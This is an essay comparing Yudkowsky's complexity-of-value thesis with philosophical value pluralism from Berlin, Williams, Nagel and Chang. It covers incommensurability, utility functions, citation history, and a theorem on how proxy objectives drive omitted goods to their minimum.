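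Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, used this distinction to correct a reading of Berlin by the political philosopher John Gray. Gray had taken incommensurability to mean that nobody can speak of progress or decline between traditions. Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, a piece for the Times Literary Supplement, replied that comparison is possible even without a precise scale. Two great writers from different traditions may be roughly comparable in merit, although neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Both may still be clearly better than a minor writer from either tradition.

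Parfit called this relation imprecise equality. If two careers were exactly equal in value, an extra hundred pounds a year in one of them would make it the better career. But when the choice is between a career in law and one in music, the extra money usually doesn't settle which is better. The careers can still be compared, because a sufficiently miserable career in law would be worse than a good one in music.

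Chang has also proposed an account of how comparison works. In an example that Blum discusses, a philosophy department must choose between a highly original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one who knows slightly more. The department should obviously hire the original candidate, who has more philosophical talent. Talent is the "covering value" here, and originality and historical sensitivity are different values that form parts of it. Mason objects that it is hard to see how the covering value fixes the weights of its parts. If it does so by definition, as a martini is defined by a certain proportion of gin and vermouth, it explains very little. If it does so because it is a value in its own right, the account risks becoming monist. Still, the example makes it very hard to claim that different values can never be compared.

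### Where the three differ

Berlin and Chang use the same word for different things, and this has made Berlin look more extreme than he was. Chang takes him to mean mainly that values are incompatible, so no one can fully realize them together. Blum reads the earlier Berlin as holding that choices between basic values have no rational solution and come down to preference, a position he at least partly gave up in the 1994 reply with Williams. If that was his view, it was a bad one, because legislatures regularly argue about liberty and equality, and the arguments are not pointless. But his position was less stark even in 1958, when he wrote that one of two conflicting principles must yield, "not always for reasons which can be clearly stated", which implies that people can sometimes state them clearly.

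Berlin and Williams therefore ended up close together on rational choice, and they differ mostly in emphasis. Berlin wrote about societies and ways of life, and used pluralism to defend political liberty. Williams was more interested in the individual who has to live with a decision, and suspected that philosophers who wanted a system were trying to make ethics too much like arithmetic. He also thought Berlin's position was incomplete as a guide to action, and warned that a pluralist who only insists on the plurality of values may become "a rueful spectator of political change".

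Nagel was more willing than Williams to look for order within ethics. He thought that moral theory could make progress on topics such as rights or welfare without first working out how to combine them. He also disagreed with Berlin about what is plural. Berlin's point was that a society can have more or less of liberty, equality, justice and mercy, but cannot have all of them in full. On Nagel's classification, even a complete list of such goods would leave out the reasons that a promise or a right gives a particular person to act, which do not depend on how much good the action does.

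## Are complexity and plurality the same claim?

Someone who read both literatures could reasonably think they make the same claim in different words. The LessWrong Wiki says that people's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, contain many elements "not strictly reducible to one another", a claim that Berlin, Williams or Nagel could have written. For example, the desire to survive accounts for an enormous number of human actions, but people also want things that don't help them survive. Pluralists argue against hedonists in the same way, with pleasure in place of survival. The wiki also draws a pluralist conclusion: if every human value is morally relevant, philosophers are mistaken to look for a manageable overarching principle of ethics.

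Yudkowsky's Arbital entry comes even closer. He writes that the basic intuition for complexity of value comes from two facts about Frankena's list, that it has more than one item and that many of the items seem to lack algorithmically simple definitions. He and the pluralists also both oppose Bentham, whom Chang uses as an example of a philosopher who treats all values as quantities of one supervalue.

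But Yudkowsky's two facts are evidence for different claims, either of which could be true without the other. The list has several items, which suggests plurality, and they are hard to define, which suggests complexity.

The length of Frankena's list is weak evidence about whether value is complex or plural. In *Ethics*, he offers the items as candidates for what it is rational to want for its own sake, and warns that they overlap. He is willing to keep all of them, provided that what counts as good is the experience of them. He then suggests that these experiences are made good by just two factors, satisfaction and some kind of excellence, which is a much shorter list. Value is still hard to describe on this account, because excellence means meeting whatever standard suits the activity, and gymnastics, science and painting have different standards. He also did not think satisfaction was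 a single quantity, since contentment and beatitude differ in kind and he considered them incommensurable.

### Four combinations

How many basic values there are is one question, and how long a program would have to be to pick out the outcomes that realize them is another. The possible answers give four combinations:

| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| **One basic value** | As much diamond as possible | As many cats as possible |
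| **Several basic values** | Liberty and equality, each with a one-line measure and no exchange rate | The goods on Frankena's list |

The definition of a fundamental value allows all four. In Blum's account, a value is fundamental if nothing has it in virtue of having some other value. A hedonist says that a painting is beautiful because it gives pleasure, so beauty is not fundamental. A pluralist may say that the painting is beautiful because of its shapes, colours and textures. These are not values, so beauty can depend on them and still be fundamental. The definition doesn't limit how many such features a value can depend on or how complicated they can be.

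An agent that wanted only diamond would be a simple monist, since it would need little more than a way to count carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The comparison only requires that such an agent be possible, and nobody proposes diamond as a theory of the good. The usual philosophical example is hedonism. In *Value Theory*, Hurka calls it the simplest theory of value because it has only one dimension, felt pleasure and pain. Whether it would also be simple to program depends on what pleasure is, and Hurka notes that hedonists disagree about that. If pleasure is any reward signal in a learning program, a few lines of code will produce it. If it is a quality that only certain states of certain brains have, its description might be very long.

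Yudkowsky compares specifying worthwhile happiness to writing, by hand, a formal rule that recognizes which pictures contain cats, and he regards both as impossible. Someone who wanted only as many cats as possible would have one basic value, but specifying it would take a very long description. The description would be long because of what cats look like, not because the person's aims conflict.

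Worthwhile happiness is a less convincing example of complex monism. Yudkowsky's imaginary programmers struggle to explain it because they also care about true beliefs and real relationships, which a pluralist would count as separate values. Mason reports Chang's warning that monists move closer to pluralism when they make their one good more complex. The warning applies when the complexity lies in several things that people might trade against one another, rather than only in the length of the physical description.

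Moore's theory is an extreme case of complex monism. Moore thought that goodness is a simple property, with no parts and no definition, and that people know it by intuition. Even though the property is simple, a machine without that intuition would need a description of everything that is good and how good it is. The description would also have to cover combinations, because Moore thought that the goodness of a whole can differ from the sum of the goodness of its parts.

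Yudkowsky himself holds that human value is both plural and complex, meaning that there are many goods and most of them have no short definition. In reality, liberty and equality are probably also distinct goods without short definitions. Dworkin and Williams disagreed about what "liberty" covers, and neither would have accepted a one-line measure of it.

"Reduce" also has a different meaning in each literature. For Chang, one value reduces to another if there is nothing more to having the first than having the second. Compression requires only that a short program produce the whole list, so values can be compressible without reducing to one another in Chang's sense. For example, if Yudkowsky's tiny program that finds human values by re-running evolution worked, human values would have a short description length, but a mother's love would still not be a form of pleasure, knowledge or anything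 else the program produced.

### Liberty and equality in numbers

Simple pluralism is the least familiar of the four, so an example may help. Suppose a country's liberty score depends on how many occupations its laws leave open, and its equality score on the poorest tenth's share of income. Both measures are crude, but each takes only a line to state. The pluralist then adds one rule, that one country is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one.

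With liberty written first, (6, 4) is better than (5, 3). But the rule does not rank (5, 3) against (3, 5), because one country has more liberty and the other has more equality. Nor can the two be equally good. If they were, anything better than (5, 3) would also be better than (3, 5). A country at (5.1, 3) is better than (5, 3), since it has more liberty and the same equality, but the rule does not rank it against (3, 5), because it still has less equality.

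Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave a version about choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. It relies on the judgment that a slightly improved legal career would still not be better than the musical one, which someone may doubt, whereas the result for the two countries follows from the rule.

No single utility function can represent this ordering. To represent it, a function would have to give one country at least as high a number as another exactly when the first is at least as good. If the function gives (5, 3) and (3, 5) different numbers, it ranks a pair that the rule leaves unranked. If it gives them the same number, it treats them as equally good, and it also places (5.1, 3) above (3, 5), because (5.1, 3) needs a higher number than (5, 3). For example, adding the two scores gives 8 for both (5, 3) and (3, 5), and 8.1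 for (5.1, 3). This respects every ranking the rule makes but adds rankings that the pluralist rejects.

The rule violates the completeness axiom of decision theory, which requires a rational agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Indifference differs from having no ranking, because any improvement to one option, however small, would give an indifferent agent a reason to choose it.

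Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that the argument can't refute completeness by itself, because it also relies on transitivity. Transitivity is the axiom that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A defender of completeness can give up transitivity instead. In the example, they would hold that (5, 3) is exactly as good as (3, 5), and (3, 5) exactly as good as (5.1, 3), even though (5.1, 3) is better than (5, 3). Raleigh is right that the argument alone doesn't show which axiom to drop. But giving up transitivity rules out a utility function just as giving up completeness does, because if one number equals a second and the second equals a third, the third can't be larger than the first.

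A set of utility functions does better. One country counts as at least as good as another if every function gives it at least as high a number. If two functions rank the countries in opposite orders, the countries stay unranked. The rule above needs only two functions, the liberty score and the equality score. Both rank (6, 4) above (5, 3), so (6, 4) is better. One ranks (5, 3) above (3, 5) and the other does the reverse, so those two stay unranked.

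Berlin and Williams would have thought this rule leaves too many pairs unranked. It does not rank (9, 3) above (3, 5), although the first country has three times the liberty and only a little less equality. A more sensible pluralist could use a narrower set of functions. Suppose that each function multiplies the liberty score by some weight between 0.4 and 0.6, gives equality the rest of the weight, and adds the results. Every function in this set ranks (9, 3) above (3, 5). At a liberty weight of 0.4 the totals are 5.4 and 4.2, and at 0.6 they are 6.6 and 3.8. But the ranking of (5, 3) against (3, 5) still depends on the weight, since the totals are 3.8 and 4.2 at the lower weight and 4.2 and 3.8 at the higher one. With equality fixed at 3, liberty has to rise above 6 before every function ranks the freer country higher. This is close to what Berlin and Williams said about justice and loyalty,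 that reason settles many of the conflicts but does not fix one rate of exchange that settles them all.

A programmer who wanted to turn the pluralist's rule into a complete ranking would have to add an exchange rate between values, and an exact rate might take many digits to write down. Leaving it out can therefore make a description of value shorter.

Philosophers who accept the arithmetic may still disagree about what the set of functions means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values describes Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal that one thing is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if people may reasonably prefer either. Each function in the set could then stand for one permissible way of weighing liberty against equality. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, which would make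 it neither true nor false that (5, 3) is better than (3, 5). Others think one ranking is correct but people don't know which. The same set could represent any of these views, so the values may not be incommensurable even if the set fits someone's judgments.

Some philosophers go further and argue that incommensurability is logically impossible. They hold that, by the logic of comparatives, one of any two things must be at least as good as the other. If they are right, the pluralist's rule does not describe betterness. But an agent could still follow the rule when choosing, and no single utility function would represent its choices.

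### Does a utility function need a common unit?

Complexity of value can seem to contradict pluralism, because Yudkowsky describes an AI's goals with a utility function, while Berlin denied that values have a common measure. Chang's analysis gives this objection some support. She argues that if no single unit measures every value, philosophers must reject any theory that arranges all values on one cardinal scale, "such as 'utility'". A cardinal scale measures how much better one thing is than another, whereas an ordinal scale only ranks them.

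Part of the objection comes from an ambiguity in the word "utility". For Bentham, utility was a real quantity, pleasure, and good things produced more or less of it. In decision theory, a utility function may only record a ranking. Suppose that liberty and equality have whole-number scores from 0 to 10, and that someone thinks any gain in liberty outweighs any loss of equality. Multiplying liberty by 11 and adding equality reproduces this ranking. For example, liberty 5 and equality 0 gives 55, while liberty 4 and equality 10 gives 54. The number 11 works because the equality scores stop at 10, and 12 would work just as well, so it does not mean that this person thinks a point of liberty is worth eleven points of equality.

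If the scores could take every value in between, no utility function would reproduce this person's ranking, even though it is complete, because each level of liberty would need its own separate stretch of the number line and there would be too many levels to fit. So values can lack an exchange rate even when every option is ranked.

When an agent uses utilities to choose between gambles, the size of the differences between them also matters, as it does with temperatures, so outcomes share a cardinal scale. But the scale need not give liberty and equality a fixed relative importance. If utility is liberty multiplied by equality, an extra point of liberty adds 3 to utility when equality is 3 and 5 when equality is 5. Such a scale is compatible with Berlin's denial that anyone can compare the two values in the abstract, but not with his view or Williams's if either means that some outcomes have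 no ranking at all.

Griffin argued that values can share a scale without a supervalue. In a passage that Mason quotes, he argues that people can rank goods by considering what they are like, and that the quantities come from the ranking. The decathlon is a rough parallel. Its scoring tables convert seconds and metres into points, although running fast and throwing far are not amounts of some third thing. But officials can agree on a scoring table, whereas a ranking of values is supposed to be correct. Griffin proposes to rank things by what they are worth to a person's life.

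Mason suspects that "worth to one's life" is itself a supervalue. If it isn't, it might be a prudential standard that people use only when moral values don't settle a question. She thinks such a standard would be fine for choosing between *Guernica* and *War and Peace*, where someone might reasonably pick the painting to impress their friends, but frivolous for settling a moral conflict.

Blum's account of fundamental values gives Griffin a reply to the charge that any common scale must be a deeper value. In Blum's example, a philosophy department compares two candidates by their philosophical talent. People have that talent partly because they are original, not the other way round, so the standard of comparison depends on the values it compares and is less fundamental than they are. If worth to a life depends on friendship, knowledge and pleasure in the same way, Griffin can keep his scale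 without becoming a monist, although this does not explain what fixes the weights.

Chang doubts the weights of values can be fixed in the abstract. She imagines an emergency-room doctor who could work twenty hours a day but works sixteen, and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals. In almost any direct choice, a life matters more than a meal. Yet the doctor has not misjudged the two values, because a good life balances them. A utility function defined over whole lives could allow for this balance, but it would have to include far more about circumstances than a list of values with one weight each. If Chang is right, pluralism gives some reason to expect complexity but does not imply it.

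Williams replied that people can weigh beauty against cost without a common unit. This shows that rational comparison does not require one, but it does not provide a utility function. Someone might weigh sensibly in each of three cases and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of numbers to the options can represent those preferences. Williams also thought that some conflicts have no rational resolution.

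Griffin's reply therefore reconciles a utility function with pluralism only for pluralists who think people can rank every pair of outcomes. A set of utility functions suits Williams better. Yudkowsky's thesis can still hold with this change, since a set of functions also has a description length. The objection shows that a single utility function assumes more than many pluralists would accept, but not that complex values can't be plural.

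### What people want and what is good

The theses also differ in subject matter. Mason describes pluralism as a claim about what value is like, and says the claim doesn't depend on any particular theory of what moral judgments are. The LessWrong Wiki's thesis is about human values, meaning what people care about, and its main evidence comes from evolution.

An argument from many desires to many goods needs a premise linking what people desire to what is good. Frankena finds the same gap in Mill's argument that only pleasure is good as an end because people desire only pleasure as an end. He points out that the argument becomes valid if Mill adds that the things people desire as ends, and only those things, are good as ends. Aristotle accepted a premise of this kind, but Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, did not. Sidgwick reviewed a range of proposed goods, much as Frankena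 did, and concluded that only pleasure was good in itself, so he could have accepted everything Yudkowsky says about the thousand shards of desire and remained a monist.

Pluralism can also hold without complex desires. If a species wanted nothing except pleasure, a pluralist who thinks that values do not depend on anyone's desires could still say that its members were missing out on knowledge and friendship. The species' simple psychology would not reduce the number of things the pluralist counts as good.

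Some writers on LessWrong connect what humans value to what is good through a theory of what moral words mean. According to the wiki, moral talk can have a definite subject matter even if many possible minds would not care about it. One commenter in a discussion there proposed that this subject matter is what is fair, just, life-preserving, happiness-creating and so on, together with what those starting values would become after better knowledge and reflection. On this view, a claim about what humans value, suitably idealized, is also a claim about what is good. But the connection depends entirely on the theory of meaning, because neither evolutionary psychology nor the counting argument about short programs could establish it.

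Another commenter on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) said that complexity of value goes naturally with moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes. If value depends on human characteristics, it can be as complicated as humans are, but there is more reason to expect simplicity if moral facts are basic features of reality, just as physicists expect basic laws to be simple. The commenter thought LessWrong was far too confident in anti-realism, and cited a survey in which 56.3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7 per cent towards anti-realism. Another participant replied that the split was narrower among specialists in the subject, at 42.5 to 38.2 per cent.

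These pairings are natural but not necessary. W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher, was a realist who thought there are several basic duties with nothing in common, and Berlin considered values both objective and plural. A realist who prefers simple theories has some reason to doubt that value has a long description, but much less reason to doubt that there are two or three basic values.

### Complex values and simple futures

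Wei Dai, a programmer who has written extensively about AI and decision theory, agreed in the post that human values are complex but disputed the assumption that an AI with complex values must create a complex future. Dai imagined an alien that has all the values of a typical human and one more, a desire to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The alien considers this goal orders of magnitude more important than all its others. While the goal is out of reach, the alien behaves much like a person. But if it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up uniformly filled with this matter. That future is simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as ours.

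Humans might be more like the alien than they seem. Wei Dai suggested that a galaxy's resources would satisfy most human values many times over, while a few might never be satisfied. Suppose that nine values can each contribute at most 10 units, and that a tenth contributes one unit for every star devoted to it. On a single planet, the nine matter most. In a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, they contribute at most 90 units out of roughly a hundred billion, so an AI that ignored all nine would lose less than a billionth of the total. Wei Dai was unsure whether human values are like this, and added that simple values need not produce a simple future.

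Neither plural values nor complex ones guarantee a varied future. The alien's values do not reduce to one another, and it values friendship for its own sake, but friendship still disappears because the alien's utility function adds everything up at a fixed rate. Under the rule that left (5, 3) and (3, 5) unranked, a galaxy devoted entirely to pleasure would be neither better nor worse than one with slightly less pleasure and some friendship, so an agent following the rule could still choose the all-pleasure galaxy.

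Wei Dai acknowledged that the argument assumes values add together. If they multiply, letting any one of the nine fall to zero makes the future worthless, so the AI has to look after all of them. Moore and Chang both thought values combine in more complicated ways than addition. Chang's example, according to Mason, is a life that gains pleasure and loses nothing else but is no better, because the added pleasure unbalances it. Griffin thought enough of one value can outrank any amount of another. A pluralist who wants to call the alien's future bad needs a claim of this kind about how values combine, and can make it even if each value takes only a line to define.

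## Did the writers on complexity of value draw on the pluralists?

Yudkowsky could have started from Berlin, Williams or Nagel and still reached a different thesis. Citations are the most direct evidence of whether he drew on them, and the early papers mostly cite other writers. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, a 2011 conference paper, has nine references, and only one is to a book by a moral philosopher, the second edition of Frankena's *Ethics*. The others include Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near*, two items by Hibbard and a web page of stories about programming blunders. The paper cites nothing by Berlin, Williams, Nagel, Ross, Moore or Stocker.

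Nine references can't show what someone has read, especially when the paper is a much shorter version of a longer one. But the Arbital entry, which had no such space limit, is similar. Yudkowsky names Bentham and Schmidhuber as people who tried to reduce value to one thing. Frankena is the only philosopher he uses for the opposite view, and he takes only Frankena's list of goods, not the theory behind it.

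Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) is a better test because it has a longer bibliography. The paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked, defends the view that human values are complex and hard to specify. It cites more than 150 works, many by moral philosophers, but none by Berlin, Nagel, Stocker or Frankena. Williams appears only as co-editor of a volume containing an essay by the utilitarian R. M. Hare. Moore appears in a footnote about whether morality rests on non-natural properties, which is a different topic from how many goods there are. The paper includes Ross's basic duties in a list of theories it has no space to examine, but cites a 2006 article on computing ethics for them. The same list includes perfectionism, for which it cites a book by Hurka.

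The writers on complexity of value do draw on philosophy. They use Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like, and recommend theories on which a person's good is what that person would want if fully informed. They also cite four entries from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on contractarianism, reflective equilibrium, virtue ethics and Kant. The encyclopedia had carried an entry on value pluralism since 2006, so they could easily have found the pluralists.

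Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that working out what people would want after reflection "may dissolve the contradictions within each person's current preferences" and make human values simpler. Berlin and Williams had argued that some conflicts between values survive reflection because they don't come from mistakes. Muehlhauser and Helm don't mention this argument. They probably would have if they had been thinking of it, so the omission is also evidence that they weren't drawing on the pluralists.

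The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides his sources in a similar way in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses Hume and Parfit to explain how a highly intelligent agent could have strange goals. He also says that it would be easier to build an AI that counts the grains of sand on a beach than one with human-like values. But on how to give an AI acceptable values, he refers readers to two works from 2011, one by the AI researcher Daniel Dewey and one by Yudkowsky.

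### Alan Carter on LessWrong

In May 2012, a LessWrong member writing as Ghatanathoah connected complexity of value with academic pluralism. In *Alan Carter on the Complexity of Value*, Ghatanathoah wrote that Carter, an emeritus professor of philosophy at Glasgow, had developed the concept independently of LessWrong. Carter called it "a plurality of values". Ghatanathoah compared Carter's criticism of the presumption that there is only one value with Yudkowsky's criticism, in *Fake Utility Functions*, of people who think they have found one great moral principle.

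Carter came to the subject through population ethics, which asks how to compare futures containing different numbers of people. If only total well-being matters, a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller population with excellent lives, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. If only average well-being matters, a single immortal, ecstatic psychopath, looked after by an unconscious machine, is better than trillions of very happy people. Carter's solution is to value both the number of worthwhile lives and average happiness, with diminishing returns for each.

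For example, suppose that a world's worth is the sum of the square roots of its scores for population size and happiness. A world scoring 100 for population size and 1 for happiness is worth 10 plus 1, or 11, and so is a world with the scores reversed. A balanced world scoring 49 for each is worth 7 plus 7, or 14, and beats both. But diminishing returns alone do not prevent the Repugnant Conclusion. If the score for population size can rise without limit, a world scoring 10,000 for population size and 1 for happiness is worth 101, which beats the balanced world. To prevent this, the contribution from population size has to level off below some ceiling.

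Carter added equality as a third value to deal with "pleasure wizards", imaginary people who turn resources into happiness so efficiently that a utilitarian should give them nearly everything. If equality matters for its own sake, efficiency alone doesn't decide who should get the resources. He also thought there could be many more values.

Ghatanathoah thought the two projects were alike because Yudkowsky wanted an ethics that a badly programmed AI could not twist into something horrible, and Carter wanted a theory of population that human arguers could not twist. Both do test a principle by asking what would satisfy it best and whether anyone would want the result. But Carter's three-value theory is plural without being complex in Yudkowsky's sense. Given measures of happiness and equality, its formula fits on one line. Nearly all of a full description would be spent defining happiness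 or a worthwhile life, and Carter's solution to the paradoxes would work even if that definition were short.

The post scored 47 points and drew 41 comments, many of them about population ethics. One commenter denied the resemblance, writing, "They really don't look that similar to me". The commenter said Carter was repairing utilitarianism against two familiar objections, while Yudkowsky was asking what utilities consist of, so that a machine could calculate with preferences without getting them horribly wrong. Ghatanathoah had made a similar concession in the post by calling Carter's use of the idea fairly unusual.

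Another commenter thought that the post still gave the impression that Carter had invented the concept, although a footnote credited Berlin and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. The commenter pointed to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry and suggested that anyone trying to bring Yudkowsky closer to mainstream philosophy should choose bigger names, such as Berlin, Williams, Nagel and Larry Temkin. The commenter also mentioned moral particularism, the view that morality depends heavily on context and does not consist solely of general principles, and observed that such a morality would be hard to compress. This idea is closer to Yudkowsky's thesis than anything in Carter's formula.

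A third reader downvoted the post without disagreeing with most of it. The reader called it "obvious stuff you should derive yourself" and said nobody should need to read philosophy to think of monism and pluralism. The distinction may well be easy to think of, but deciding which side is right is harder, as Sidgwick's defence of hedonism and Hurka's argument with Stocker show.

### The charge of restatement

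Nobody seems to have argued at length in print that complexity of value merely restates value pluralism. The nearest thing is *Value Pluralism and AI*, a short online essay from 2023, which finds "an obvious pluralism of value" in *Fake Utility Functions* and remarks that Yudkowsky called it complexity instead. The essay treats the two theses as one under different names but doesn't compare them. It is friendly to Yudkowsky, recommends both him and Berlin to readers, and doesn't accuse him of failing to give credit. It also proposes that international law require every AI and every owner of one to adopt a document explaining a plurality of values.

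A critic could make a much stronger case from the resemblances between the two literatures. The LessWrong Wiki denies that people's values reduce to one another, just as the pluralists do, and Yudkowsky argues against Bentham much as they argue against hedonists. The critic would say that, apart from what it shares with pluralism, the work on complexity of value contains only a vocabulary of programs and bytes.

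This is right about irreducibility but wrong about the rest, because values that do not reduce to one another could still have short descriptions. The critic's best reply is that most of Yudkowsky's evidence that the description is long is also evidence of irreducibility, since the programmers trying to explain worthwhile happiness keep discovering further goods. Yudkowsky often argued for irreducibility and length together, which makes the charge understandable.

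### What later alignment papers assume

Later researchers might have taken up pluralism even if the early ones did not. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined the theories of value implicit in the field's research papers. They began with four papers on training AI systems from human preferences, each with more than 1,000 citations. They selected an initial 576 from the papers of 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, sorted them by citation count, and kept 94 after discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing.

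Five of the authors coded the papers, with two reading each one. They answered thirteen questions about each paper, including whether it defines value, whether it treats value as single or plural, and whether it uses utility maximization. They could also answer that a question did not apply or that the paper was unclear. They found that 79 per cent of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82 per cent use preferences in place of values, and 87 per cent use utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly. Only 9 per cent base values on principles.

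The coding of monism and pluralism is much less reliable. The raters agreed on it only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for utility maximization. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.22 for monism and pluralism and 0.37 for utility maximization. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85 per cent, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70. Any count of monist and pluralist papers based on this coding deserves little weight.

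The definitions may be part of the trouble. The rubric calls a theory pluralist if it has more than one dimension of value and they can't be collapsed into one. If a paper trains a model to be helpful, honest and harmless and then combines the three into one reward, one rater could reasonably see three values and another a single scale. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory contains several basic values, but Smart and colleagues describe it as ultimately monist because it settles conflicts by a hierarchy of importance. Ranking values doesn't reduce them to one, though. Smart and colleagues also write that pluralism recognizes values as culturally relative, a view Berlin took care to reject.

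For the same reason, the 87 per cent figure does not show that most of the field is monist. Smart and colleagues argue that optimizing for preferences commits researchers to believing, among other things, that values are monist. But a utility function can rank outcomes that contain several basic goods, so a researcher who uses one is committed to a complete ranking but need not believe there is only one basic good. The sample also makes a high figure likely, because all four starting papers train models on preferences and papers that cite them tend to do the same. Smart and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, since utility maximization is built into learning from human feedback.

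The figure for missing definitions is more useful here, because researchers who never say what they mean by values probably didn't take a theory of them from Berlin or Yudkowsky. Smart and colleagues do report a recent "pluralist turn", in which researchers try to accommodate diverse viewpoints, but accommodating people who disagree is different from showing that there are several basic values. The earliest papers in the sample date from 2016, so none of this is evidence of what Yudkowsky had read by 2007.

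### Was it a rediscovery?

Calling the thesis a rediscovery could mean that someone had already reached its conclusion, that Yudkowsky reached it independently, or that he owed earlier writers credit. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

By 1920, Lamprecht had defended pluralism, the view that human values do not reduce to one another. Berlin, Williams and Nagel had made it well known before 2007. It is doubtful that it had been established as true, because philosophers still disagree about it. Yudkowsky took one side of an open dispute, and his claim about description length went beyond what pluralists had to defend.

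It is harder to establish that Yudkowsky reached the idea independently. He argued from natural selection and the design of AI, without obviously drawing on Berlin, and the citations are consistent with his having found the idea himself. But his citation of Frankena comes from 2011, four years after the first essays, so it doesn't show whether he knew the textbook when he wrote them. Pluralist ideas also circulate outside philosophy departments, and people pick them up without remembering where. Ghatanathoah looked for signs that Carter had learned from LessWrong and found only that Carter had criticized a philosopher who knew an economist who knew Robin Hanson, the economist behind the blog Overcoming Bias. That search gives no evidence of whether academic pluralism influenced Yudkowsky.

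Ghatanathoah also took Carter's agreement as a sign that LessWrong might be onto something. A commenter was more cautious, saying that independent invention is evidence that an idea is attractive and thus, one hopes, true. The support is weaker still if both men relied on the same intuition, that a future devoted to a single measure of happiness would be bad, because sharing an intuition doesn't test it.

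How much credit a writer owes depends on what they took and what kind of work they were writing. Nobody has produced evidence that Yudkowsky borrowed an argument from the pluralists without saying so, and he did name Frankena when he used Frankena's list. A writer who reaches an idea independently has not stolen it, but should cite earlier work on learning of it, and the writer of a scholarly article is expected to look for such work. There was therefore little obligation to cite the pluralists in the blog essays of 2007. Muehlhauser and Helm had more, since their academic chapter surveyed moral philosophy at length. The omission is hardest to excuse in the Arbital entry. Yudkowsky last edited it in April 2016, almost four years after a reader had named Berlin, Williams and Nagel on the website he founded, though nothing shows that he saw the comment. One sentence pointing to the three would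 have been enough for the claim that the goods on Frankena's list do not reduce to one another. The claim that no short program captures those goods did not require citing them, because none of them had made it.

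## What did the link to specification and optimization add?

Berlin, Williams and Nagel wrote about people who must choose between values they hold. A judge torn between justice and mercy cares about both, and knows that either decision will sacrifice something that matters. Yudkowsky's argument concerns an agent that pursues some human values and is indifferent to the rest. Such an agent feels no conflict when it sacrifices something outside its goal, because it doesn't count that as a loss. If the complexity thesis added anything new, it was a claim about what this kind of agent does to the world as it becomes more powerful.

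### Twelve units and three goods

The mechanism starts with a goal that omits something people value. Producing or protecting the omitted thing takes time, matter or money that could go to the things the goal counts. A weak optimizer may be unable to redirect much of this, but a strong one keeps going until nothing is left for the omitted thing. Omitting a good is therefore worse than giving it a low weight. Someone who thinks friendship matters very little will still refuse to trade all of it for a small enough gain in something else, whereas an optimizer whose goal leaves friendship out will give up all of it for any gain, however small.

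Suppose that a community has 12 units of resource to divide among health, knowledge and friendship, and that the true value of a split is the cube root of the product of the three amounts. The best split gives each good 4 units and has a value of 4. But the community hands the decision to a machine that ignores friendship and scores a split by the square root of the product of health and knowledge. The table runs from a split with a great deal of friendship to the one the machine scores highest. The last column gives the true value if it is instead the sum of the square roots of the three amounts.

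| Health, knowledge, friendship | Machine's score | True value if goods multiply | True value if square roots add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2 | 3.17 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 3 | 4.5 | 3.93 | 5.97 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 5.5 | 3.12 | 5.69 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 5.9 | 1.91 | 5.31 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 |

At first the incomplete goal does some good, because the community had too little health and knowledge. Going slightly too far does little harm, since at (4.5, 4.5, 3) the community still has about 98 per cent of the best possible value. Most of the damage comes late. With 0.2 units of friendship left, the community still has nearly half of the best possible value, and it loses all of this when the machine moves those last 0.2 units, a sixtieth of the total resource.

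If the square roots add, the machine ends at the same split but keeps about 82 per cent of the best value. If the amounts themselves add, it loses nothing, since every way of dividing the 12 units is worth 12. Each case has three goods, so the number of goods alone doesn't determine how bad the omission is. With a hundred goods, leaving one out loses about half of one per cent of the best value if their square roots add, but still loses all of it if the goods multiply.

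So the harm depends on how hard the machine optimizes and on how the goods combine. Pluralism alone fixes neither of these.

### The omission theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell had earlier stated informally. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of them. The human always prefers more of every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. Each attribute has a minimum level. Limited resources restrict which states are feasible, and raising any attribute uses up some of those resources. The only assumption about the robot is that it moves through feasible states towards the highest available proxy score.

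Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. If some omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy score, then use the freed resources to raise something the proxy counts. The original state would therefore not have had the highest score. The argument doesn't depend on how many attributes the designer remembered, so a designer who lists 99 out of 100 still ends up with the hundredth at its lowest level.

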